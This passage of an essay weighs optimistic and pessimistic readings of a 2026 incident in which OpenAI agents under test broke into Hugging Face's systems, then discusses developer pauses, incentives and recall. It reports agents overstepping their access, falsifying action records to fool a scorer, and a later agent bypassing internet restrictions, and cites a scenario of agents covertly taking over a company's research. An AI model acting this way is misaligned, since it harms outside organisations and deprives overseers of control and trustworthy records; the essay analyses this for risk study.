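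A badly configured test is a very ordinary fault, and fixing one doesn't require a new science of minds. But the same mistake with a spreadsheet program would not lead to break-ins at three organisations. The more a system can do on its own, the more harm a small human error can cause, so developers have to make fewer of these errors just to stay as safe as they were.

### Two readings of the same summer

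An optimist can say that the July break-in is just what they predicted. A system far from superintelligent misbehaved, people noticed, and within weeks its makers had published the causes and begun repairs. The agents were poorly organised and sometimes got in each other's way, and some refused to take part. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

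OpenAI also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is good evidence that known precautions work, but weaker evidence that people will use them, because OpenAI had these precautions in July and left them out of the tests.

A pessimist would point out that the fault was discovered only after the agents had reached another company's computers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the fault's discovery. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security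 alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, was more alarmed after the investigation than before. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were looking for an answer key. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within another six months, and that the operation could gradually take over the company's research and then its later models.

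Her figure expresses alarm rather than a measurement, because nobody has a scale on which a break-in is half a takeover. Most of the steps she describes after the hidden operation are also conjecture, and Sienicki and Sienicki would want separate evidence for each. Her worry about future warnings is better founded. The agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. These attempts were aimed at the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records. If later systems falsified records more skilfully, people would take longer to notice a problem and might never notice it.

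The main difficulty in July, though, was that staff misjudged what they had noticed. Two weeks before the break-in, they had traced the alarm of 27 June to the tests, which left enough time to act, but they decided that the tests could go on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and says that OpenAI's report leaves open what standards the industry should adopt.

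It would help to know why they misjudged it, but OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). (Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed came from July.) The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. After a plane crash, investigators can normally ask what the airline knew and when. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants something closer to this for AI. Companies would keep a log of such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

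A later incident suggests that OpenAI had learned to react faster but had not removed the underlying problem. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got round the company's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, whereas in June a much more serious alarm had not been enough to stop one test. Within days it also announced that it was pausing other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools.

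### Whether developers can afford to stop

These pauses are evidence for premise 4, because OpenAI lost time and money by making them. In August it had already stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October, is an even better example. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do. If the report is right, OpenAI found a flaw by testing before release and gave up a product because of it, which strongly supports Pinker's argument.

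Anthropic's record is less encouraging. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so a company can stop without having promised to, but those pauses lasted only weeks. The promise mattered most for a long pause, during which a rival could overtake the company, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop when that could happen.

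Such a promise is hard to keep. For example, suppose a pause would cost a company 100 million dollars and reduce the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would do 50 billion dollars in damage, but the company would have to pay for only 5 billion of it.

value of the pause to everyone: 0.01 × 50 billion = 500 million

value of the pause to the company: 0.01 × 5 billion = 50 million

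The pause is well worth it for society as a whole, but it loses the company 50 million dollars. It also protects the public less if a rival carries on and takes the same risk. A law that made companies pay for more of the damage would help with ordinary accidents, but much less with a takeover, after which there might be no court to enforce it.

Byrnes thinks competition would be a danger even if the technical problem had an easy solution, because someone might still build a machine that pursues a goal very strongly and gives too little weight to obeying people. If ten developers could build such a machine, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of using the solution, the chance that all ten would use it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Byrnes accepts that one bad machine need not be fatal. The outcome would also depend on regulation and on whether attacking with such machines is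 easier than defending against them, which he considers very uncertain. LeCun would expect the well-behaved machines to win.

Some models will also be impossible to recall. OpenAI expects many models from other developers to reach comparable abilities soon, including ones that anybody can download. The airline could ground every Comet because it knew where they all were, but nobody can find and shut down every copy of a downloaded model.

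Commercial pressure affects even modern aviation. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. American regulators let the others keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second crash in March 2019 killed 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and American airlines could not fly it again until late 2020, despite Boeing's losses. OpenAI, by contrast, will decide for itself when its training is safe enough to resume.
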